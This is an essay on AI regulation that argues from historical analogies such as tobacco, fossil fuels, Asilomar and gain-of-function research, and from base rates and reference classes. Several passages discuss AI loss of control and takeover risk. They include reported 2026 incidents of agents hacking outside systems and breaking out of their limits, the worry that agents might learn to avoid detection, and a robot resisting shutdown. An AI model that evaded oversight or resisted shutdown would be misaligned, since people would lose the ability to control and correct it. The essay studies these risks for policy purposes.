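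Governments also need time to build the authority to respond. LawAI argues that they need years to acquire the capacity to oversee very powerful AI, so they cannot wait until it arrives to start. *Radical Optionality* warns that delay is tempting under uncertainty but has its own risks. Kapoor and Narayanan partly agree, and their work does not give legislatures a reason to do nothing. They call the American government's work on resilience underwhelming so far, and they predict that neglecting resilience will force governments into harsher measures later.

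Electricity, blenders and online shopping caused harms that people could notice, survive and correct, and most current uses of AI are similar in this respect. Explosives and dangerous pathogens can do irreversible damage in a single event, so governments restrict access to them despite their legitimate uses. The case for waiting to regulate AI is therefore good for most applications but poor for the few abilities that could cause a disaster without warning. It is a strong argument against licensing every general-purpose model, but a much weaker one against testing frontier models for those abilities.

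## Tobacco, fossil fuels and recombinant DNA as arguments for acting early

People who want early AI rules cite cigarettes and fossil fuels, which did damage for decades after their makers had reason to expect it. Legislators often add social media as a more recent example. The history of cigarettes is mainly evidence about the harm done by waiting. Advocates of early rules also cite the molecular biologists who stopped some of their own experiments in 1974, before anyone had come to harm, and whose pause offers evidence about how much is lost through caution.

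### Three cases in the California report

In September 2024, after vetoing a bill on the most powerful AI models, Governor Newsom asked three scholars to advise California on how to govern them. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) took no position on any bill. They looked for past moments when a different rule could have changed the outcome, and chose the histories of cigarettes, fossil fuels and the early internet.

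Studies in the early 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer, and in 1954 the American Cancer Society found a 52% higher death rate among smokers. The cigarette companies' own research confirmed the danger, but they paid for public statements that stressed doubt. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on each packet that smoking might be hazardous. The companies had lobbied for this warning and against stronger proposals, including a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on every packet. The federal rule then overrode stricter state efforts. In 1998 the four largest companies settled with 52 state and territorial attorneys general, at an estimated cost of $200–240 billion over the first 25 years. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that companies should have to disclose what they know about a product's risks, and that someone independent should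 check it.

The oil companies' knowledge was more speculative. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, warned of melting ice caps and rising seas, and said that carbon dioxide levels might rise 25% by 2000. They rose about 14%. Exxon's scientists later forecast global warming quite accurately, while the company told the public that such forecasts were uncertain. In 1980 the institute published a booklet that played down the problem, six months after an engineer had warned its task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt". Bommasani and colleagues conclude from this case that simulations can justify action before any harm appears, and that outside experts should assess a risk when the people who know most about it have money at stake.

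The internet is the weakest of their cases. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on the network. It spread out of control and compromised 5–10% of them within a day. Bommasani and colleagues argue that researchers had known of such weaknesses for decades, and that policymakers missed their chance to build in security before the design became fixed. The Internet Governance Project's hostile response, *A review of the draft report of the California working group* (2025), argues that policymakers had no such chance. The internet's basic protocol did not exist two decades before the Morris worm. Nobody could have known then what a secure global network would need, and early control would probably have protected the telephone companies from competition.

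The review is right about the dates, but it also accepts that people can anticipate problems three or four years ahead, which is far enough for many AI rules. For example, officials who revise a disclosure law every year do not need to know what AI will be like in 2050.

Bommasani and colleagues also chose their cases knowing how each had ended, so the cases cannot show how often warnings are correct.

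### From the cases to the recommendations

Bommasani and colleagues use the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index as evidence that AI companies are secretive, since the history of cigarettes can't show this. The index scored 14 AI developers on how much they tell the public. The average was 47% for information about risks, 31% for what developers do to reduce them, and 15% for the effects of models after release. The recommended disclosures cover those subjects, along with the sources of training data, protection against theft and tests before release.

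Companies can disclose only the faults they have found. Outside researchers might find others, but companies' terms of service often forbid them to look. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for protection. Bommasani and colleagues favour a "safe harbor" that would protect good-faith testers from bans and lawsuits.

Their third recommendation is to protect whistleblowers. Existing laws mostly protect employees who report violations of the law. An AI company that released a model in violation of its own safety policy might not be breaking any law, so Bommasani and colleagues suggest that legislators consider covering good-faith reports of danger as well. The history of tobacco would have supported this recommendation, although they do not base it on that history. In the mid-1990s Jeffrey Wigand, a former head of research at Brown & Williamson, accused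 the cigarette maker of manipulating nicotine, and the company sued him for breaking a confidentiality agreement.

These measures would produce information without letting a government block a model. The San Francisco Public Press reported that Senator Scott Wiener drew on the recommendations in writing SB 53, and that technology experts who wanted the state to act cited the delays in regulating social media and tobacco.

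### Whether disclosure would have prevented the harm

The second of the five questions is which feature of the source case made a rule necessary. Concealment, the supposed answer for tobacco, explains only part of the delay. The US Surgeon General told the public in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer. About 42% of American adults smoked the following year, and it took more than 40 years for that share to fall below 20%. Taxes and bans on smoking indoors probably caused much of the decline.

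Concealment explains even less of the delay over climate change. Independent scientists had reached conclusions similar to Exxon's, so governments would have learned little about the physics from the company's research, though publishing it would have made denial harder. In 2006 the economist Nicholas Stern estimated for the British government that ignoring climate change could cost at least 5% of the world's output every year, compared with about 1% for reducing emissions. Governments had that estimate and still moved slowly. Bommasani and colleagues accept that transparency is not enough on its own.

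But secrecy matters more for AI than it did for cigarettes or oil. Epidemiologists could study smokers without asking a tobacco company, and anyone with the right instruments could measure carbon dioxide in the air. Nobody outside an AI company can test an unreleased model without the company's permission. This difference strengthens the argument for outside evaluation.

### What AI developers know and publish

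Some people who commented on the draft California report objected that AI companies are much more open than tobacco companies were. Plenty of evidence supports this. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) recounts that in September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users had hidden their countries while asking its model Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) notes that companies have also disclosed several incidents in which their models hacked outside systems.

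Kayser-Bril, who argues that AI companies have reversed the tobacco strategy, suspects their motives. In March 2023 several executives, including Elon Musk, called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it. Kayser-Bril thinks talk of extinction drew attention away from proven harms such as discrimination while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. That is possible, but competition explains the executives' failure to pause equally well, because a company that stopped alone would have fallen behind. The companies' warnings could also be true even if the companies benefited from making them.

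Companies may publish some of what they know and still hold back the rest. AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* argues that AI firms do a large fraction of all safety research and have become less open about the results. For example, two agent attacks in 2026 became public only after the Hugging Face incident. Even Anthropic's disclosure about pathogens left out the institutions and countries involved, which made it hard for sceptical virologists to check.

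The evidence that companies could be hiding also differs. Smokers were already dying when cigarette makers suppressed their research. AI developers mostly have test results and forecasts about disasters that have not happened, so they are closer to the oil companies of the 1970s. Forecasts are easier to dispute than deaths, which is another reason to let independent experts examine them.

The claim that AI companies behave like tobacco companies is therefore poorly supported, but the case for a disclosure law does not depend on it. Such a law makes sense if developers know things about their models that outsiders cannot discover, and sometimes benefit from withholding them. A company that already publishes its findings would lose little. Roll Call quotes Senator Andy Kim's worry that voluntary commitments may prove to be "empty declarations". A legal duty would still apply if a company changed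 its mind about disclosure.

### Social media as the legislators' example

American politicians cite social media more readily than tobacco, perhaps because many of them were in office when it spread. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Senator Schiff (2026) writes, "We failed on social media (and still are)," then calls for independent monitors inside AI companies. Smith (2026), in *Politicians couldn’t keep kids off social media. They’ll try again with AI*, reports that leaders of both parties are trying to confront AI before it becomes as widespread as online video.

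In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, released internal research that the company had concealed, in which some teenage girls reported that Instagram made them feel worse about their bodies. The size of the harm is much less certain than it is for cigarettes. The US National Academies reviewed the research in 2023 and did not find support for the conclusion that social media changes adolescent health at the population level. Experts for Meta and YouTube argued in court in March 2026 that the evidence against the companies' products was too weak. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but the evidence is in fact mixed.

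Legislators usually cite the case to criticise Congress, and that criticism is better supported. In July 2024 the Senate passed a bill on children's safety online by 91 votes to 3, but the session ended without a House vote. Haven (2026), in *Democrats Have A Mandate. They Can’t Repeat Congress’s Tech Governance Failures*, blames the industry's money and access, and its warnings that regulation would harm the economy and national security. If she is right, the same could easily happen with AI, because some of the same companies are involved and they are repeating those warnings.

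Her explanation is a reason to expect AI laws to be late or weak, but it cannot show which law to pass. Someone who thinks Congress should have kept children off social media and someone who only wanted a privacy law can both say that Congress failed.

### The 1974 pause and the Asilomar conference

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow this recombinant DNA inside bacteria. They favoured *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. The Scientist's *Another Asilomar?* describes the fear that such bacteria might pick up dangerous genes and even transmit cancer.

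In July 1974 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, including giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics and inserting DNA from animal viruses. The committee had no power to enforce its request, but researchers widely complied. The following February about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide whether the pause should end.

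Participants at the Asilomar conference agreed that most recombinant DNA research should go ahead with precautions that matched the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of precaution.

| Risk | Example of an experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Combining DNA from bacteria that exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats; no eating, drinking or smoking |
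| Low | Combining DNA from harmless species that do not normally exchange genes | No drawing up liquids by mouth; safety cabinets for work that could create a spray |
| Moderate | Putting animal-virus genes into bacteria | Gloves, restricted access and air pressure that keeps microbes in; weakened bacteria |
| High | Making a very virulent human pathogen resistant to more antibiotics | Air locks, showers and treatment of air and waste; bacteria that have passed rigorous tests of whether they can spread |

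They also deferred some experiments altogether, such as cloning DNA from the most dangerous pathogens or genes for toxins.

Berg and colleagues considered biological barriers the most important safeguard. If researchers used bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, a spill would matter much less. Suitable strains did not yet exist, and it took more than a year to develop and approve one.

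The participants expected the rules to change. They planned for protection to be strictest at the beginning and recognised that many of the hazards might turn out to be smaller than they feared. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, issued guidelines in 1976 that were modelled on the conference's work, according to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*. The agency began to relax them in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt or needed only simple precautions.

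### Why both sides claim the outcome

Supporters of precaution point out that scientists kept to their pause on some recombinant DNA experiments, resumed work within months and went on to found a successful industry, with no known outbreak. Critics reply that there was no outbreak because there had never been much danger. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter calling for the pause, came to regard it as a mistake.

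The rules hindered some research. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to clone the human insulin gene had to travel to a high-containment laboratory in England. Its rivals at the new company Genentech used DNA made from chemicals, which the rules did not restrict in the same way, and succeeded first.

The absence of recombinant DNA accidents could mean either that the precautions worked or that the danger was small, so other evidence is needed to choose between these explanations. In the late 1970s, government scientists exposed mice to bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus and found that the bacteria were very poor at infecting the mice. After the rules were relaxed, laboratories around the world made recombinant DNA routinely and still caused no epidemic. The danger from ordinary experiments was therefore far smaller than many people had feared.

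That does not make the pause a mistake, because nobody had this evidence in 1974 and the pause delayed a limited set of experiments for about seven months. The criticism applies more strongly to the guidelines that followed, which restricted some harmless work for years.

### What carries over to AI

Someone who cites Asilomar could be arguing that AI researchers should pause voluntarily, or that governments should require stricter precautions as the danger increases. The first of the five questions distinguishes these conclusions, and the history supports one more than the other.

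The voluntary pause worked in a small community with little commercial money at stake; Genentech was not founded until 1976. Many of the leading researchers knew one another, and most depended on public grants that they could lose by ignoring the later guidelines. Frontier AI developers are companies competing for large revenues, and the March 2023 call for a moratorium had no comparable effect. The analogy fails on the third question because AI lacks the feature that made the pause hold.

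Commercial rivalry is less of a problem for the argument for graded precautions, though it means that someone must enforce them. Some developers already grade their own precautions. Anthropic modelled its AI safety levels loosely on the biosafety levels of microbiology laboratories, and it applies stricter safeguards to models that could help people with basic technical training make weapons. But AI has no good equivalent of the weakened bacterium, because a stolen model works just as well on the thief's computers as on the developer's.

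Asilomar's organisers also left biological weapons off the agenda. The Soviet Union was then starting to use the new genetic techniques in its secret weapons programme, and the conference did nothing to stop it. An agreement among AI companies would likewise do nothing to stop a government that was developing dangerous models in secret.

### Gain-of-function research

The fifth question is whether a rival source case supports the same conclusion. One such case in biology is gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a microbe a new ability, such as spreading more easily, in order to study it. In 2011, teams in the Netherlands and the United States produced versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers paused this work for about a year, but the dispute continued. The US government stopped funding some of the experiments from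 2014 to 2017 and announced new restrictions in July 2026.

In *Regulate or die!*, Honigsbaum (2026) compares warnings about AI with the fears about recombinant DNA research and asks whether the AI warnings are overblown, without claiming to know the answer. He was responding to Amodei's account of five pathogen cases, one of which involved making bird flu spread more easily between mammals. The virologist Kristian Andersen dismissed many of the examples as "just basic research" with frightening names, and objected to companies deciding which research should continue. The synthetic biologist Drew Endy called AI's present effect on biological risk "modest". Honigsbaum adds the need to find people willing to do the work to the practical obstacles that Kapoor and Narayanan describe.

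These doubts are about whether Claude helps people make dangerous viruses, and have little bearing on whether developing AI is itself like laboratory work from which something might escape. People who make that comparison do not agree on policy either. The Washington Examiner's *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures* likens recent AI incidents to laboratory leaks and calls for federal guardrails, but rejects anything as extreme for AI as the July ban on funding gain-of-function research. The virologist Rasmussen (2026), in *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons*, resents criticism from an industry with breaches of its own, and notes that virologists already answer to institutional, local, federal and sometimes international rules. If that is the right standard for dangerous research, her comparison supports regulating AI developers more.

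Gain-of-function research also suggests that it may be hard to repeat what happened after Asilomar, when biologists relaxed the rules for recombinant DNA. They could do so because they could test the main fears safely, and because a common danger would have shown up in thousands of ordinary experiments. But a pandemic that began in a laboratory would be so rare that decades without one would prove little. One may even have happened already, since the influenza virus that spread around the world in 1977 was nearly identical to strains from about 1950 and probably came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial.

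Researchers can test for some AI dangers safely, as they could for those of recombinant DNA. They can measure whether a model helps novices with a laboratory procedure, for example, and officials can loosen a rule if it does not. The chance that an AI system escapes human control is harder to measure safely, and a few years without an incident would be weak evidence that it was low. An expiry date would have suited Europe's rules on genetically modified crops, but a rule meant to prevent loss of control should not lapse just because nothing has gone wrong yet.

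## Counts over many technologies and the choice of reference class

People who argue from a single historical case choose that case, often knowing how it ended. Supporters of early AI rules can pick tobacco, and opponents can pick Golden Rice. Some researchers try to avoid this problem by counting outcomes across many cases.

Suppose engineers have records of 200 bridges of one design, and 4 of them collapsed within fifty years. The base rate of collapse, meaning the share that collapsed, is 2%. Someone who knows nothing else about a new bridge of this design can start from 2% and adjust it as they learn more. Researchers have similarly collected cases of regulatory false alarms, sudden jumps in technology, and valuable technologies that people declined to pursue.

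### How often regulators act on a false alarm

A false alarm is a warning of serious harm that led to regulation and proved unfounded. In 2001 the European Environment Agency published a volume of cases in which governments had ignored early warnings. Its editors had asked industry for examples of false alarms but got no suitable ones. For *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), a chapter in the agency's second volume, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They collected 88 alleged false alarms in health and environmental regulation, most of them from a few works.

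Only four cases met both criteria for being counted as genuine: a regulator had acted on the suspected risk, and later evidence gave "high confidence" (at least 67%) that the risk did not exist.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| No regulator acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
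| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

From 1977 the United States required a warning label on saccharin, a sweetener, because it caused bladder cancer in rats, apparently by a mechanism that does not operate in people. American regulators also approved no new uses of food irradiation for about twenty years, although it proved safe for consumers. The other two false alarms led to government programmes rather than product restrictions. In 1971 officials had farmers plant extra corn to offset expected losses from a blight, which did little damage when it returned. In 1976 President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu after an outbreak among soldiers at one base. The epidemic never came, but about 40 million people had the vaccine,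 which appeared to cause a rare nerve disease in roughly one in 100,000 to 200,000 of them.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is no reason to avoid precautions where they are warranted. But their 88 cases are accusations, not a sample of precautionary rules, so 4 in 88 doesn't measure how often such rules turn out to be mistaken. A fair sample might contain a smaller share of false alarms, since critics presumably listed the worst cases they knew, or a larger one, since nobody complains about a useful product that a company never developed because it expected regulators to reject it.

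The undecided cases matter even more. Setting aside the 24 cases in the table's third, fourth and fifth rows leaves 64. The share of false alarms among these is 6% (4 of 64) if all 32 undecided risks are real, and 56% (36 of 64) if none is. The undecided cases include genetically modified organisms, and the US National Academies' 2016 review of modified crops has since strengthened the argument that at least the fears about eating them were a false alarm.

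The count comes from Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner's *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). Cox, in *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), also argues that the study labelled many uncertain risks as real, for instance by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort some cases differently. The study's definition of a false positive also excludes rules that are much too strict for a small but real danger, which is what many opponents of AI approval expect. The count therefore shows that long lists of supposed false alarms deserve checking, but it is weak evidence about how often precaution is excessive.

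The swine flu programme is also a useful precedent for the timing of rules. One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. Others thought distributing it would then take too long. A legislature faces a similar choice when it decides whether an AI testing law should take effect only once models reach a specified ability. Waiting for the trigger avoids unnecessary testing if the alarm is false, but only works if testers can be ready before the danger arrives.

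### How often technology jumps

People who would wait for harm before regulating AI expect its abilities to grow gradually enough for governments to react. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, examined how often other technologies had improved abruptly. It measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. If an invention raises it to 800 five years later, that is 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

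In a survey of 38 trends, 12 (32%) contained at least one jump that clearly broke with the past and equaled more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, put the speed of messages about 2,000 years ahead of the trend, and nuclear weapons put the energy released per kilogram of explosive about 7,000 years ahead. The two AI trends in the survey showed no jump of even ten years, either in the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 or in the error rate of AlexNet, an image-recognition system that impressed researchers in 2012.

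These trends are not a random sample, because AI Impacts looked for technologies in which progress had likely jumped. Discover reported that AI Impacts offered $50 to $500 for strong examples. AI Impacts therefore treats its figures as a loose upper limit for technology in general. A separate count, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies, or 24%.

The 32% also depends on the period studied, since it counts a jump at any point in that period, which ranged from a few years for some trends to thousands of years for others. On average, a trend had about one large, clear jump per thousand years, or a 1% chance per decade. For a jump in any one AI ability in the next ten years, a reasonable starting estimate is therefore closer to 1% than to 32%, although a jump in any of several dangerous abilities would matter.

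A technology may also jump on one measure but not on another. Nuclear weapons were a huge advance in energy per kilogram, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. In AI, a model's score on a test could rise smoothly, but the damage could rise suddenly once the model was able to complete a cyberattack.

Even if technologies rarely make a century's worth of progress in one jump, that would not make it safe to wait to regulate AI. New frontier models appear every few months and a law can take years to pass, so ordinary progress could outpace legislation without a sudden jump.

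### Technologies that people declined to pursue

Opponents of a pause or ban often say that nobody gives up a valuable technology. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for counterexamples, in which someone could have expected large gains but held back because of harms to others. Its researchers found candidates by brainstorming, reading and asking around, then chose promising ones to study. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* reports on three:

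- Geoengineering could limit global warming, for example by spreading particles in the upper atmosphere. It might be worth $1–10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much, but opposition from scientists and campaigners has prevented most experiments.
- Many countries have blocked or limited nuclear power, sometimes at a cost of tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year.
- Human challenge trials, which deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, might have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month. Drug companies did not run one until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route.

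AI Impacts' biggest doubt about these cases is whether any particular person or company was tempted to pursue the technology. A vaccine that arrives a month early saves many lives, but its maker may earn little more from it. AI companies expect to keep a large share of what their models are worth, so they are probably more tempted.

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas reports collecting a much longer list of about 160 candidates, many of which still need analysis. The examples in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) include most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered, a design for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and an early Soviet version of the internet. Maas thinks such lists are too short because unbuilt machines leave few records and people later assume that the machines would never have worked.

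A researcher looking for examples of restraint is just as likely to make the opposite error and include projects that were simply bad investments. Cost, for example, was one reason nobody finished a nuclear-powered aircraft. Neither collection counts the cases where people were tempted and went ahead, so neither can supply a base rate. They do show that states and companies sometimes give up technologies that look valuable, which refutes the claim that they never do.

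Maas does not expect restraint over AI to be easy. It was more likely in the past when a technology promised no profits along the way, when a single institution controlled it or when the public disliked it. He finds these conditions absent or weaker for AI. (The biologists' pause before Asilomar also came before there was much money to lose.)

Two of these collections treat nuclear power differently, which shows that counting cases still requires judging each one. AI Impacts includes it as a valuable technology that many countries wrongly held back, while Hansen and Tickner deny that it was a false alarm, citing accidents, waste and cost.

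### The reference class problem

A base rate also depends on which cases go into the count. Suppose that 10 of the 200 bridges stand on soft clay, and that 3 of the 4 collapses were among them. The base rate is 30% for bridges on clay and about 0.5% for the rest. An engineer planning a bridge on clay should use the 30%. But suppose the new bridge will also be made of steel, and that none of the 50 steel bridges in the records has collapsed, though all of them stand on rock. The clay bridges suggest a high risk and the steel bridges a low one, and the records include no steel bridge on clay.

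This is the reference class problem. An event's probability can change with how people classify it, and the event itself does not determine which classification is correct. Critics usually raise the problem against theories that define probability as a frequency, but the philosopher Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that other theories face versions of it, including those that treat probability as a degree of belief.

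The choice of class makes an enormous difference to the risk of human extinction from AI.

| Reference class for advanced AI | Record | Starting estimate |
|---|---|---|
| New technologies | None has caused human extinction | Close to zero |
| Predictions of doomsday | None has come true | Close to zero |
| Arrivals of a more capable species | Every other human species still alive when *Homo sapiens* appeared has since died out | Very high |

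The historical record would contain no human extinctions however dangerous technology was, because nobody would be left to record one. Their absence is therefore less reassuring than it looks. Smaller disasters are more informative because people survive to record them.

The high figure depends just as much on the choice of reference class. It comes from counting other human species, which were our closest competitors. If the class is large mammals in North America, roughly 70% of genera vanished around the time people spread there, though a changing climate probably contributed. If it is all mammals since 1500, fewer than 2% of species have died out. All three figures describe what happened to animals that shared the planet with a more capable species, and they differ mainly because they count different groups of animals.

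### Hanson and Yudkowsky on the outside view

Forecasters call an estimate based on the record of similar cases an outside view, and one based on the details of the case at hand an inside view. The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued about which to use for AI since at least 2005, when Yudkowsky wrote that no past situation was similar enough to AI to permit an outside view. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005), Hanson answered that past predictions of events supposedly unlike any other were a relevant class. Yudkowsky replied that this was still only choosing an analogy, even if it was presented in statistical terms.

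Hanson's own preferred reference class is the few times when economic growth suddenly accelerated, including the arrival of farming and industry. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, each change took less time than the previous economy had needed to double in size. Farming economies doubled about every 860 years, and the industrial economy now doubles about every 15. Hanson extrapolated that after another such change, the economy might double every week or two. He also inferred that the gains would be spread fairly widely, as they had been before, and that a single AI project was unlikely to take over the world.

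Yudkowsky's *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010) objects that forecasts of self-improving AI based on farming and industry get their credibility from much better evidence about other kinds of forecast. In one experiment, students expected to finish essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before. They said they had usually finished one day before in the past too, so their own records would have predicted the result. Those records covered the same kind of task as the new essay, whereas farming, industry and self-improving AI are not the same kind of thing.

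Yudkowsky calls the dispute over which class AI belongs to "reference class tennis". One person groups AI with failed prophecies, Hanson groups it with farming, and Yudkowsky could group it with the origin of life. Whatever happens, someone can later say that it resembled their class. Yudkowsky would rather reason about causes, even if the resulting predictions are vague.

Hanson replied in the comments that he had never tried to end the discussion, and that inside and outside views differ only in degree. For him, the important question is how well tested a forecast's concepts are. Economic growth has a long statistical record, but few people have made successful forecasts from ideas such as "self-improving" intelligence.

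Yudkowsky is right that four or five very different events cannot support a precise forecast. But Hanson's challenge remains, because a causal story about an unprecedented machine has no track record either. A forecaster can put some trust in reference classes when several plausible ones give similar answers. For extinction from AI, the estimates range from almost no chance to near certainty, so base rates settle very little and the argument depends on evidence about AI itself.

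### The species comparison

The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls one version of the species comparison "the gorilla problem" in *Human Compatible* (2019). Gorillas and humans share ancestors, and the survival of gorillas now depends on what humans decide. Russell asks whether people could keep control of their future alongside machines much more intelligent than they are. As a solution, he proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore defer to them.

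Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw a far bleaker conclusion in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They too start from the power that intelligence gave humans over other animals, and they use evolution to explain why an AI might want things its makers never intended. Natural selection gave our ancestors a taste for sweet food because such food supplied energy, but their descendants invented sweeteners with no calories. They argue that training similarly rewards an AI for useful behaviour but may leave it with desires that make it behave differently once it has more options.

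Critics object that the comparison treats a designed product as an evolved competitor. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in *Scientific American* in 2019 that the drive to dominate comes from natural selection, not from intelligence. AI never had to compete for food or mates, so it need not have that drive. Developers also choose what to reward and can test, retrain or withdraw a model, while gorillas never had that kind of control over humans.

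This is a strong objection to the idea that intelligence alone makes a species dangerous. It is weaker against an account based on how humans actually destroyed other species, often by clearing forests for farms without any wish to dominate the animals living there. The damage came from a combination of superior ability, aims that required the same land, and too little concern for whatever was in the way. A machine could have all three without having evolved. In Russell's example, a robot resists being switched off only because it cannot fetch the coffee if it is off.

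The two sides dispute whether advanced AI will have such aims, and the history of gorillas cannot settle the question. Dogs are a source case that supports the opposite conclusion, since people shaped wolves into companions by choosing which ones to breed. But dogs never became more capable than their breeders. The species comparison therefore makes loss of control easier to take seriously as a possibility, but it doesn't give a probability, and Yudkowsky's own objection to reference class tennis rules out using it to estimate one.

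### Whether extinction probabilities can guide policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there are only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and that all three fail for extinction from AI.

1. Induction estimates the probability from past cases, as car insurers do. Human extinction by AI has no suitable reference class.
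2. Deduction derives it from a reliable theory, as astronomers partly do for asteroids. Nobody has an equivalent theory of technological progress and human institutions.
3. Subjective estimation relies on a forecaster's judgment, which a good record on ordinary questions does not validate for very rare events.

They also suspect that the published estimates are too high, because AI researchers are a self-selected group and because a common scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that then happens. Averaging many forecasts does not remove a bias that the forecasters share. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, few participants changed their minds, even though participants could earn money by persuading others.

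Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should adopt policies that would be useful even if the risk were negligible, and should reject restrictions on AI development.

Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accuses critics of using such estimates in policy of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability expresses a degree of belief and can be assigned without a table of past cases. But these critics accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events. They object that a government owes the public a better justification than someone's degree of belief.

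*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman 2024), by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, gives a more practical reply. It argues that numbers make forecasters accountable, because others can check who has been right about AI so far, whereas a vague warning can never be proved wrong. This works well for forecasts that come due within a few years, but nobody can check a forecast of extinction by 2100 in time to use the result.

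Uncertainty also counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's own conclusion. Their claim that restrictions are likely to increase existential risk is also a judgment about the probability of an unprecedented event. They reply that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit people's freedom. That principle concerns who must justify a rule and does not reduce the risk, so a legislature that declines to act is still assuming that the danger is low enough.

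Legislators can avoid relying on a precise figure by asking whether a rule would be worthwhile across the range of credible estimates. A disclosure law probably would be, but a ban on more capable models would be worthwhile only towards the upper end, and Narayanan and Kapoor find that estimates that high lack justification.

The agent incidents of 2026, such as the Hugging Face attack, supply some of the evidence that was lacking in 2024. People have now lost control of AI systems, at least briefly, and researchers can count the cases. If companies reported every such incident along with how many agents they had run, researchers could estimate how often agents break out of their limits and whether the rate is falling. Estimating the probability of extinction from that rate would still require a rule that relates minor incidents to catastrophic ones, as physics relates small asteroids to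 large ones. No one has found such a rule for AI, and if agents learned to avoid detection, small incidents would look rarer even as the danger grew.

Forecasting has improved too. In 2026 AI systems caught up with strong human forecasters on questions that resolve within months. These results support forecasting AI's progress towards clearly defined milestones. A government could use such forecasts to estimate when models will be able to carry out a particular kind of cyberattack unaided, and have its testers and defences ready before then. The results do not answer the objection about extinction, since Narayanan and Kapoor consider success on short-term questions uninformative about rare disasters.

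## Which comparisons people use, and whether comparisons change opinions

An analogy's influence has to be studied separately from its logic, because a poor analogy can persuade people and a good one can fail to. Some researchers have collected the comparisons people make about AI. Others have run experiments to test whether comparisons change opinions, though almost all of these experiments concern other subjects, such as crime or war.

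### Maas's 55 analogies

Matthijs Maas, who compiled the 55 analogies in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, sorts them into five themes.

| Theme | Example | What the example draws attention to |
|---|---|---|
| What AI is | A black box | Nobody can fully explain its decisions, so it is hard to hold anyone accountable |
| How AI works | Autocomplete | It imitates intelligence without understanding |
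| How people relate to AI | An animal | It acts by itself, so someone must answer for what it does |
| What AI is used for | Electricity | It affects every industry and may change who gets rich |
| AI's side effects | A pollutant | It makes online information less reliable |

The collection also includes nuclear weapons, as a comparison for AI's strategic importance to states. Aircraft, medicines and tobacco are missing, probably because people usually mention them to compare how governments treat an industry, not to say what AI is. Maas does not count how often people use each analogy, so "the new electricity" is one entry and so is "mind children", the idea that AI systems are humanity's offspring.

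Maas argues that metaphors influence policy at five stages, and gives historical examples for each.

1. Invention. In the early 1950s Soviet campaigners denounced cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, as a bourgeois pseudoscience. Soviet philosophers rejected the comparison between people and machines, and researchers came to treat computers as tools to think with, not as machines that think. The Soviet Academy of Sciences did not recognise the term "AI" until 1987.
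2. Research on a technology's effects. The likeness between computer code and legal texts encouraged legal scholars to study what software does to society.
3. The political agenda. Campaigners against blinding lasers and landmines gained support by describing the injuries these weapons cause. The same approach worked less well against "killer robots".
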